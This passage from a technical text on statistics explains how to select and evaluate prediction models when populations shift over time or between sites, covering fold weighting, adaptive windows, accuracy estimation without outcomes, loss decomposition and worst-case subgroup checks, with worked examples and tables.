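The proof assumes that the distance between the distributions in periods t and t′ is at most L·|t − t′|^α, where L and α describe how fast the population can change. The distributions in old folds may therefore be far from the future distribution. Moving weight to recent folds reduces the drift term but increases the noise term, because the choice then depends on fewer test cases. The figures below are for 20 folds.

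| Weights | Share on the newest five folds | Noise factor, √(Σ wₖ²) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 0.22 |
| Halved every five folds | 53% | 0.28 |
| Newest fold only | 100% | 1.00 |

Halving the weights every five folds going back in time more than doubles the influence of the newest five but raises the noise by a quarter. Using the newest fold alone makes the noise four and a half times what it is with equal weights. Collecting four times as many cases in each period halves the noise but does not reduce drift, so larger samples strengthen the case for favouring recent folds.

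If all folds are weighted equally, a longer record can lead to a worse choice of feature. Baranovski simulated data with four features and slowly changed which one was most useful. Once the record was long enough, weighting the folds equally selected the feature that had become the least useful, because most folds came from the period when it was the most useful.

### Earnings and flight delays

Baranovski then tried the weightings on two American records. In both, each candidate used a single characteristic, was fitted on a five-period window, and was tested on one period at a time. He drew samples of different sizes from each period and used the full data to determine which candidate was best.

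The earnings record covers full-time workers from 1975 to 2025. Each candidate rule predicted hourly wages from one characteristic: education, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin, or marital status. Sex was the best single predictor until 1982, and education has been the best since 1983. With 2,000 workers a year, choosing the rule that scored best on the newest fold alone gave the wrong choice mainly in 1983, because the latest test data came from a year when sex was still the best predictor. When older folds also counted, with weights that halved every five years, the choice did not switch to education until 1988. With equal weights, it did not switch until 1990.

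The table gives the average excess loss when the selected model predicts wages for the years 1986 to 2025.

| Workers sampled per year | Newest fold only | Halved every five years | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0118 | 0.0022 | 0.0034 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |

One year of tests is enough to rank the candidates when there are 2,000 workers, so the newest fold does best, but a single year is far too noisy when there are only 50. The choice makes little difference with large samples, where the loss is about 0.28 and even equal weights raise it by only about 0.3%.

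The flight record covers monthly arrival delays from 2010 to 2025. The candidate predictors were departure hour, airline, origin, destination and day of the week. Departure hour was the best predictor in 137 of the 186 months tested. Another predictor sometimes did slightly better, usually for only a month or two.

Equal weights did best at every sample size of 250 or more flights a month, and using only the newest fold did worst. With 2,000 flights a month, equal weights selected departure hour every time, while the newest fold kept switching to whichever predictor had been best the month before. Noise cannot fully explain these poor results, because the newest fold still did worse than equal weights when Baranovski scored each fold on every flight in its test month. The best predictor in one month was often not the best in the next. With 100 or fewer flights a month, every weighting did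 badly because the fitting samples were too small for candidate predictors with many categories, such as airport.

The right weighting therefore depends on whether a change lasts. If it lasts, old folds support a choice that is now wrong, and an analyst with large samples should rely mostly on recent folds. If changes soon reverse, averaging over a long record is better. Weights that halve every five periods were a reasonable compromise and never the worst of the three weightings, but with 250 flights a month their excess loss was 2.4 times that of the best decay rate.

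Changes that recur on a schedule need a different approach. If December differs from other months in the same way every year, last December may be a better guide to next December than November is. Even then, the final model will not suit December if the analyst fits it only to the preceding summer and autumn. Baranovski tried weighting the flight folds by calendar month and found no real benefit. When a characteristic other than departure hour was best in one month, it was best again in the same month a year later only 12% of the time.

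These results show the direction of the trade-off better than its size. The noise terms in the limit are about 200 times the excess loss that Baranovski observed, so nobody could use the formula to predict how well a selected model will do. He also chose the flight record to study changes that do not last, and two records are too few to show how often changes persist in other fields.

### Letting the data choose the window

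*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) estimates a fixed model's current loss by averaging its losses over the latest k periods, with k chosen from the data. A larger k reduces noise but may include periods when the model performed differently.

Suppose the loss changes by at most Δ from one period to the next and each period supplies one case. The average loss over the k most recent periods then has an error of at most about (k − 1)·Δ + 1/√k, ignoring constants and logarithms. The k that minimizes this bound is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), so if Δ becomes eight times as large, the best window is a quarter as long and the bound doubles.

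Analysts rarely know Δ, so Han and colleagues estimate the bias of each window from the data:

1. For every possible window, calculate the average loss and an allowance for noise.
2. Compare that average with the average of each shorter window. Subtract both windows' noise allowances from the difference, and count anything left above zero as bias.
3. Add the largest such bias to the window's own noise allowance.
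4. Choose the window with the smallest total.

For example, a model with 1,000 cases a month had an error rate of 10% for nine months, then 30% for the latest three. The table uses two standard errors as a simple allowance for noise.

| Window | Average error rate | Noise allowance | Detected bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30% | 2.9 points | 0 |
| 3 months | 30% | 1.7 points | 0 |
| 4 months | 25% | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
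| 12 months | 15% | 0.7 points | 12.7 points |

The method picks three months and correctly estimates the current error rate at 30%. To compare two models, it applies the same steps to the difference between their losses. To choose among more than two, it runs these comparisons as a knockout tournament.

Han and colleagues prove that the chosen window does nearly as well as the best window, whatever the pattern of past change. They assume that the loss has a known range, cases are independent, and the analyst has some outcomes from the current period. Their experiments used a smaller noise allowance than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the version they tested.

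The method was tested on two real data sets. One task was to estimate the share of each week's machine-learning preprints that concerned deep learning, and this share changed slowly. The other was to predict flat prices in Dubai, where the market changed more abruptly. The table shows average errors for models selected using windows of different lengths, measured in weeks for the preprints and months for the flats.

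| Window used to select the model | Error on preprints | Error on flat prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0067 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.069 |
| 16 | 0.0024 | 0.071 |
| 64 | 0.0017 | 0.091 |
| 256 | 0.0019 | 0.095 |
| Chosen from the data | 0.0024 | 0.071 |

The method was never the best, but it avoided the worst choices in both cases. A fixed window of 16 periods did equally well on both, though an analyst would not have known in advance to choose 16.

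The guarantee covers the current period, so using the selected model in the next one assumes that the population will not change much. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not look for trends or seasons. On the flight data, large monthly samples would tend to make the method treat last month's differences as real and shorten the window, which is the wrong response to changes that are about to reverse.

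Baranovski suggests choosing the weights by checking how each option would have done in earlier periods. This could help where the record already contains several changes, but it would not have helped with the earnings data in 1982. Sex had been the best predictor in every year since the record began, so an analyst would have had no reason to favour recent folds. Education became the best predictor in 1983.

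## What can be detected before outcomes from the new population arrive

An analyst in 1983 who knew the sex, age and education of that year's workers, but not yet their wages, could have compared those workers with earlier ones. The comparison would have shown whether the makeup of the workforce had changed, but not that education had replaced sex as the best predictor of wages.

Researchers have devised checks to use before outcomes arrive. These checks differ in what data they need from Q and in what they can show about the outcome rule (how the outcome depends on the features).

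| Check | Data needed from Q | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that separates source cases from target cases | Features | Whether the mix of features has changed |
| Accuracy estimate from confidence or disagreement | Features | Accuracy in Q, if an assumption about the outcome rule holds |
| Decomposition of a fall in performance | Features and some outcomes | How much of the fall comes from the features and how much from the outcome rule |
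| Worst-case check | None | The lowest performance on any large enough part of P |

### Telling source cases from target cases

The classifier used to compute importance weights, which predicts whether a case came from P or Q, can also measure how much the features differ between P and Q. If its AUC on held-out cases is 0.5, it distinguishes the two samples no better than chance. Ploddi and colleagues list this technique as "adversarial validation".

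A high AUC shows that the distribution of the features has changed, but the change may be harmless. In the earlier example with one feature, Y = X + noise and the rule is "predict X". If the mean of X rises from 0 in P to 3 in Q, the classifier has an AUC of 0.98, but the rule's mean squared error stays at 1. If instead the slope falls to 0.2 and the distribution of X stays the same, the AUC is 0.5, but the error rises to 1.64.

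Even under covariate shift, a small change in the population can greatly increase a rule's error rate if it affects cases the rule often gets wrong. Suppose a rule is wrong for 90% of patients with a rare condition and for 5% of everyone else. If the share of patients with the condition rises from 1% to 5%, the rule's error rate rises from 5.9% to 9.3%. A classifier that used the condition to separate the two samples would have an AUC of only 0.52.

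The classifier is more useful for finding out what has changed. For example, if a laboratory has started to report a blood test in different units, that test will be the feature that best separates the samples, and the hospital can convert the units.

### Whether similar samples give similar results

Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, call a classifier of this kind a membership model. Their model includes the outcome as well as the features, so it can be fitted only after outcomes arrive. They use it to judge whether an external validation tested a rule's reproducibility or its transportability.

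They fitted a rule for diagnosing blood clots in the leg to 1,295 patients and tested it on three other samples.

| Sample | AUC of the membership model | Patients with a clot | AUC of the rule | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | – | 22% | 0.79 | – |
| Validation 1 | 0.56 | 16% | 0.76 | Too high |
| Validation 2 | 0.71 | 13% | 0.82 | About right |
| Validation 3 | 0.68 | 23% | 0.85 | Too low |

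The rule ranked patients best in the two samples that differed most from the derivation sample. Debray and colleagues expected this because the predicted risks were more spread out there, which usually makes patients easier to rank. An analyst can calculate that spread from features alone, and so can anticipate a change in discrimination before outcomes arrive. But the spread did not reveal the calibration problem in the first validation sample, where the predicted risks had almost the same average and spread as in the derivation sample but fewer patients had clots. The membership model also barely detected this difference, because the outcome was only one of its many variables.

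Researchers still use the membership model with outcomes included, as in *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders*, a 2025 clinical study.

Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, found a much closer link between similarity and calibration. They studied patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. They fitted models at each hospital to predict whether the cancer would return within five years, then tested them at the others. They analysed patients who had surgery alone separately from those who also had chemotherapy, with five hospitals in each analysis.

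The calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, was larger when the two hospitals' patients differed more. The rank correlation between this difference and the error was 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. Models fitted to surgery-alone patients at Johns Hopkins had an error below 0.10 in Rotterdam and Yokohama but nearly 0.35 in Graz. Researchers who had tested these models only in Rotterdam and Yokohama might have concluded that the models would work almost anywhere.

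The measure of similarity included outcomes, so this result does not show that comparing features is enough. A much cruder measure, the difference between two hospitals in the share of patients alive without a recurrence after five years, did at least as well for surgery alone and equally well with chemotherapy. Its correlations with calibration error were 0.80 and 0.74, respectively. That share was 22% at Johns Hopkins, 25% in Rotterdam, 24% in Yokohama and 62% in Graz. If the features explained none of the 40-point difference between Johns Hopkins and Graz, predictions from Johns Hopkins would be off by about 40 points in Graz. The actual error was nearly 35 points, which suggests that the features explained little of the difference.

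The correlations are also less certain than they look, because the 20 pairs in each analysis come from only five hospitals. Still, a hospital that knows its own recurrence rate could reasonably use it to choose among published models. For surgery alone, the models from the most similar hospital had the lowest or second-lowest calibration error at all five hospitals. However, the Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland but little help in deciding whom to treat, because it gave most patients there a risk between 20% and 45%.

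### Estimating accuracy from confidence and disagreement

Other methods try to estimate a classifier's accuracy in Q directly. Most classifiers give a probability for their chosen answer, called the confidence. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on cases from Q, but a model calibrated on P is often overconfident elsewhere. Garg and colleagues use the confidence only to sort cases into two groups:

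1. Measure the classifier's error rate on held-out cases from P.
2. Find the threshold for which the share of those cases with a lower confidence equals the error rate.
3. Estimate the error rate in Q as the share of cases there with a confidence below the same threshold.

For example, suppose 10% of the answers in P are wrong and 10% have a confidence below 0.7. If 25% of the answers in Q have a confidence below 0.7, the estimated error rate in Q is 25%.

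Another method is to train two neural networks on the same data from different random starting points and use the share of cases in Q on which they disagree as the estimate of the error rate. Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many shifts. The table shows how far, on average, the estimates were from the true accuracy, in percentage points.

| Target data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
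|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 14.5 |

Thresholded confidence gave the most accurate estimates on every shift, and on the first three they were accurate enough to be useful. All three methods did worst when Q contained subtypes missing from the training data, which is when an analyst would most need a warning.

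*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates the line relating models' accuracy in P to their accuracy in Q without using outcomes from Q. It relies on how often two models agree, which can be measured from features alone. For neural networks, agreement in P and agreement in Q often follow a line with almost the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. The two lines do not match for other families of model. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) proves that even for a simple type of model, the linear pattern may not appear, and that the lines can have different intercepts when it does. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also notes that neither line holds under every kind of shift.

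These methods work only if wrong answers tend to be uncertain or inconsistent, and a shortcut can produce wrong answers that are neither. The earlier classifier of cows and camels, which weights shape and background equally, is 92% accurate in P. When the backgrounds are reversed, its accuracy falls to 50%, but the estimate from thresholded confidence would be 79%. Two such classifiers fitted to large samples would have nearly identical weights, so they would agree on almost every photograph and make the same mistakes. Garg and colleagues prove that their method can still estimate accuracy when a shortcut changes, but their proof uses a simple model in which the other feature separates the two classes perfectly.

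*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* argues that such estimates are good on average across many shifts but do not show whether any one of them is right. It proposes an upper bound on the error instead. The analyst trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the first as often as possible in P and disagree with it as often as possible in Q. Suppose the first classifier has an error rate of 5% in P, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of cases in P and 30% in Q. Adding the 28-point increase in disagreement to the 5% error rate gives a bound of 33%, before allowing for sampling error. The bound is valid if the first classifier's error rate increases from P to Q by no more than its rate of disagreement with the critic. In the paper's experiments, the bound held almost every time.

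### Why every such estimate needs an assumption

The earlier argument about two worlds with the same P still holds when the analyst also has features from Q. If the worlds differ only in the outcomes in Q, confidence and disagreement are the same in both, because they depend only on the models and the features. Any estimate of the classifier's error rate in Q is therefore off, on average, by at least half the difference between the two true error rates in at least one of the worlds.

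The medical test is a realistic example. When 15% of patients in Q test positive, the error rate is 13% under prevalence shift and 28% under covariate shift. Any method of estimating the error rate must therefore be off by at least 7 percentage points, on average, in one of these cases. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping normal distributions, in which the two assumptions lead to different error rates for every classifier.

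More extreme pairs are easy to construct. If a classifier has an error rate of 10% in Q, reversing every yes-or-no outcome there would raise the error rate to 90% without changing any features. Nobody expects such a reversal, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the outcome rule.

Collecting more cases without outcomes shows more precisely how the features are distributed in Q, but it cannot show which outcome rule applies there. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the right one at a stated rate.

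Recent methods still depend on assumptions that link P to Q. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) estimates the accuracy of image classifiers under covariate shift. Most research makes strong assumptions about where a change comes from, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which instead studies cases in which the population changes and the data become faulty at the same time.

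### Splitting a fall into its parts

Once a hospital has enough outcomes, it can test the rule directly. Fewer outcomes may not be enough to fit a new rule but may still show why the old one is doing badly. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Tiffany Cai, Hongseok Namkoong and Steve Yadlowsky, splits a rise in a rule's loss into parts caused by changes in the features and a part caused by a change in how the outcome depends on them.

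Outcome rules can be compared only at feature values that occur in both populations. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared population, whose density at x is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). It consists mainly of cases that are common in both P and Q. The method has five steps:

1. Calculate the rule's average loss on held-out cases from P and on cases from Q.
2. Fit a classifier that estimates c(x), the probability that a case with features x came from Q, adjusted as if the two samples were the same size.
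3. Weight each case from P by c(x) and each case from Q by 1 − c(x). Both weighted samples now have the shared population's mix of features.
4. Calculate the weighted average loss in each sample.
5. Put the four averages in order, from P to Q, and record the change at each step.

In the earlier example of young and old patients, young patients make up 80% of P and 30% of Q, and their average loss is 0.1 in both. The average loss for old patients is 0.3 in P and 0.45 in Q.

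| Mix of patients | Outcome rule | Average loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (80% young) | P | 0.140 | – |
| Shared (58% young) | P | 0.183 | +0.043 |
| Shared (58% young) | Q | 0.246 | +0.062 |
| Q (30% young) | Q | 0.345 | +0.099 |

The remedy depends on which change is large. If the first is large, Q has more of the cases that were already hard to predict in P, and refitting the prediction rule to reweighted data from P may help. If the second is large, the outcome rule has changed, and the analyst needs either outcomes from Q to fit a new prediction rule or an extra feature that would make the outcome rule the same in both populations. If the third is large, the prediction rule does badly on cases that were rare or absent in P, and the analyst should collect more of them.

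The split can understate the effect of a changed outcome rule because it uses Q's outcome rule to calculate the third change. In the example, the loss in Q would have been 0.24 if the outcome rule had stayed the same, so the new rule adds 0.105 to the loss, compared with 0.062 in the split. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split is somewhat arbitrary in places.

The researchers tested the method on a rule that used census data to predict whether people had jobs. They fitted the rule in West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, but in Maryland its accuracy was 61%. The changed outcome rule accounted for 6.3 percentage points of the fall, with a standard error of about 1, and the changed features for 2.1. The rule did not use education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When the researchers added education and refitted the rule on West Virginia data alone, its accuracy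 in Maryland rose to 70%. This demonstrates the remedy well, but they had left out education on purpose, so they knew what to look for.

Another of their tests shows that the split is only a rough guide. They fitted a rule to data with too many people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The third change was the largest, accounting for 5.2 of the 7.5 points, which would suggest collecting more data on older people. But reweighting the existing data alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

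The method also showed why a technique for adapting neural networks to new data had failed on satellite images. The technique trains a network to find features that look the same in P and Q. Compared with plain training, it reduced the accuracy lost to changed features from 7.4 points to 1.7, but increased the accuracy lost to a changed outcome rule from zero to 5.3. A source-target classifier would have detected little difference between the new features in P and Q, even though the network was no more accurate in Q than with plain training.

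The number of outcomes needed depends on the size of the fall. With 100 people, the standard error of the accuracy in Maryland would be about 5 points, too large to divide a fall of 9 points into three parts. The method also needs some overlap between P and Q. It applies only to measures that average a loss over individual cases, so it cannot directly split a fall in AUC.

### Worst cases within the source population

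A developer may have no data from Q, or may not know where people will use the rule. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, calculate the highest average loss among all subgroups that make up at least a fraction α of P. The developer chooses which attributes can define the subgroups, such as age and income. The result is the average loss over the fraction α of people with the highest expected loss given their attributes.

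Suppose a rule has these error rates:

| Patients | Share of P | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Young, urban | 50% | 5% |
| Old, urban | 30% | 10% |
| Young, rural | 15% | 20% |
| Old, rural | 5% | 40% |

The overall error rate is 10.5%. The worst 20% of the population are the rural patients, whose error rate is (5 × 40% + 15 × 20%)/20 = 25%. The worst 10% are all the old rural patients and a third of the young ones, and their error rate is 30%. If the error rate within each group stays the same, the overall error rate will be at most 25% in any new population where no group is more than five times as common as in P.

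The developer can also start from the highest acceptable error rate. If that is 20%, the rule's error rate is acceptable in every subgroup that makes up at least 30% of P. Li and colleagues call this minimum share a certificate of robustness, and a lower share means a more robust rule.

In real data, the developer has to estimate the expected loss for each combination of attributes. Sorting patients by their actual losses would not work, because the worst 10% would all be patients whose predictions were wrong. Li and colleagues fit a second model that predicts the loss from the attributes and then correct for that model's errors.

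The worst subgroup may differ from P in ways that are unlikely in practice. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) describes a method that lets the developer hold some variables fixed while others change. For example, doctors at a new hospital might order fewer blood tests for the same kinds of patient. Suppose a rule is wrong for 5% of patients who have had a test and 20% of those who have not. Half the patients are old, and doctors test 80% of the old and 40% of the young. The worst half of patients has an error rate of 17%, but most of them are young. If the worst half must have the same age mix as before, its error rate is 15.5%, which is a better guide to what a change in testing alone could do.

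*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) limits how much a mechanism, such as the decision to order a medical test, can change, and describes that change with a few numbers. Without that limit, the worst case in one of its examples was a hospital that tested every healthy patient and no sick ones.

All these checks use only cases that P already contains. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will do in intensive care, where some events occur that never happen in an emergency department. The checks also don't cover a change in the outcome rule for cases with the same features. In the one-feature example, "predict X" has a squared error of 1 at every value of X in P, so its worst-case error over subgroups defined by X is also 1, however small the subgroup. Its error is 1.64 in the population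 where the slope is 0.2.
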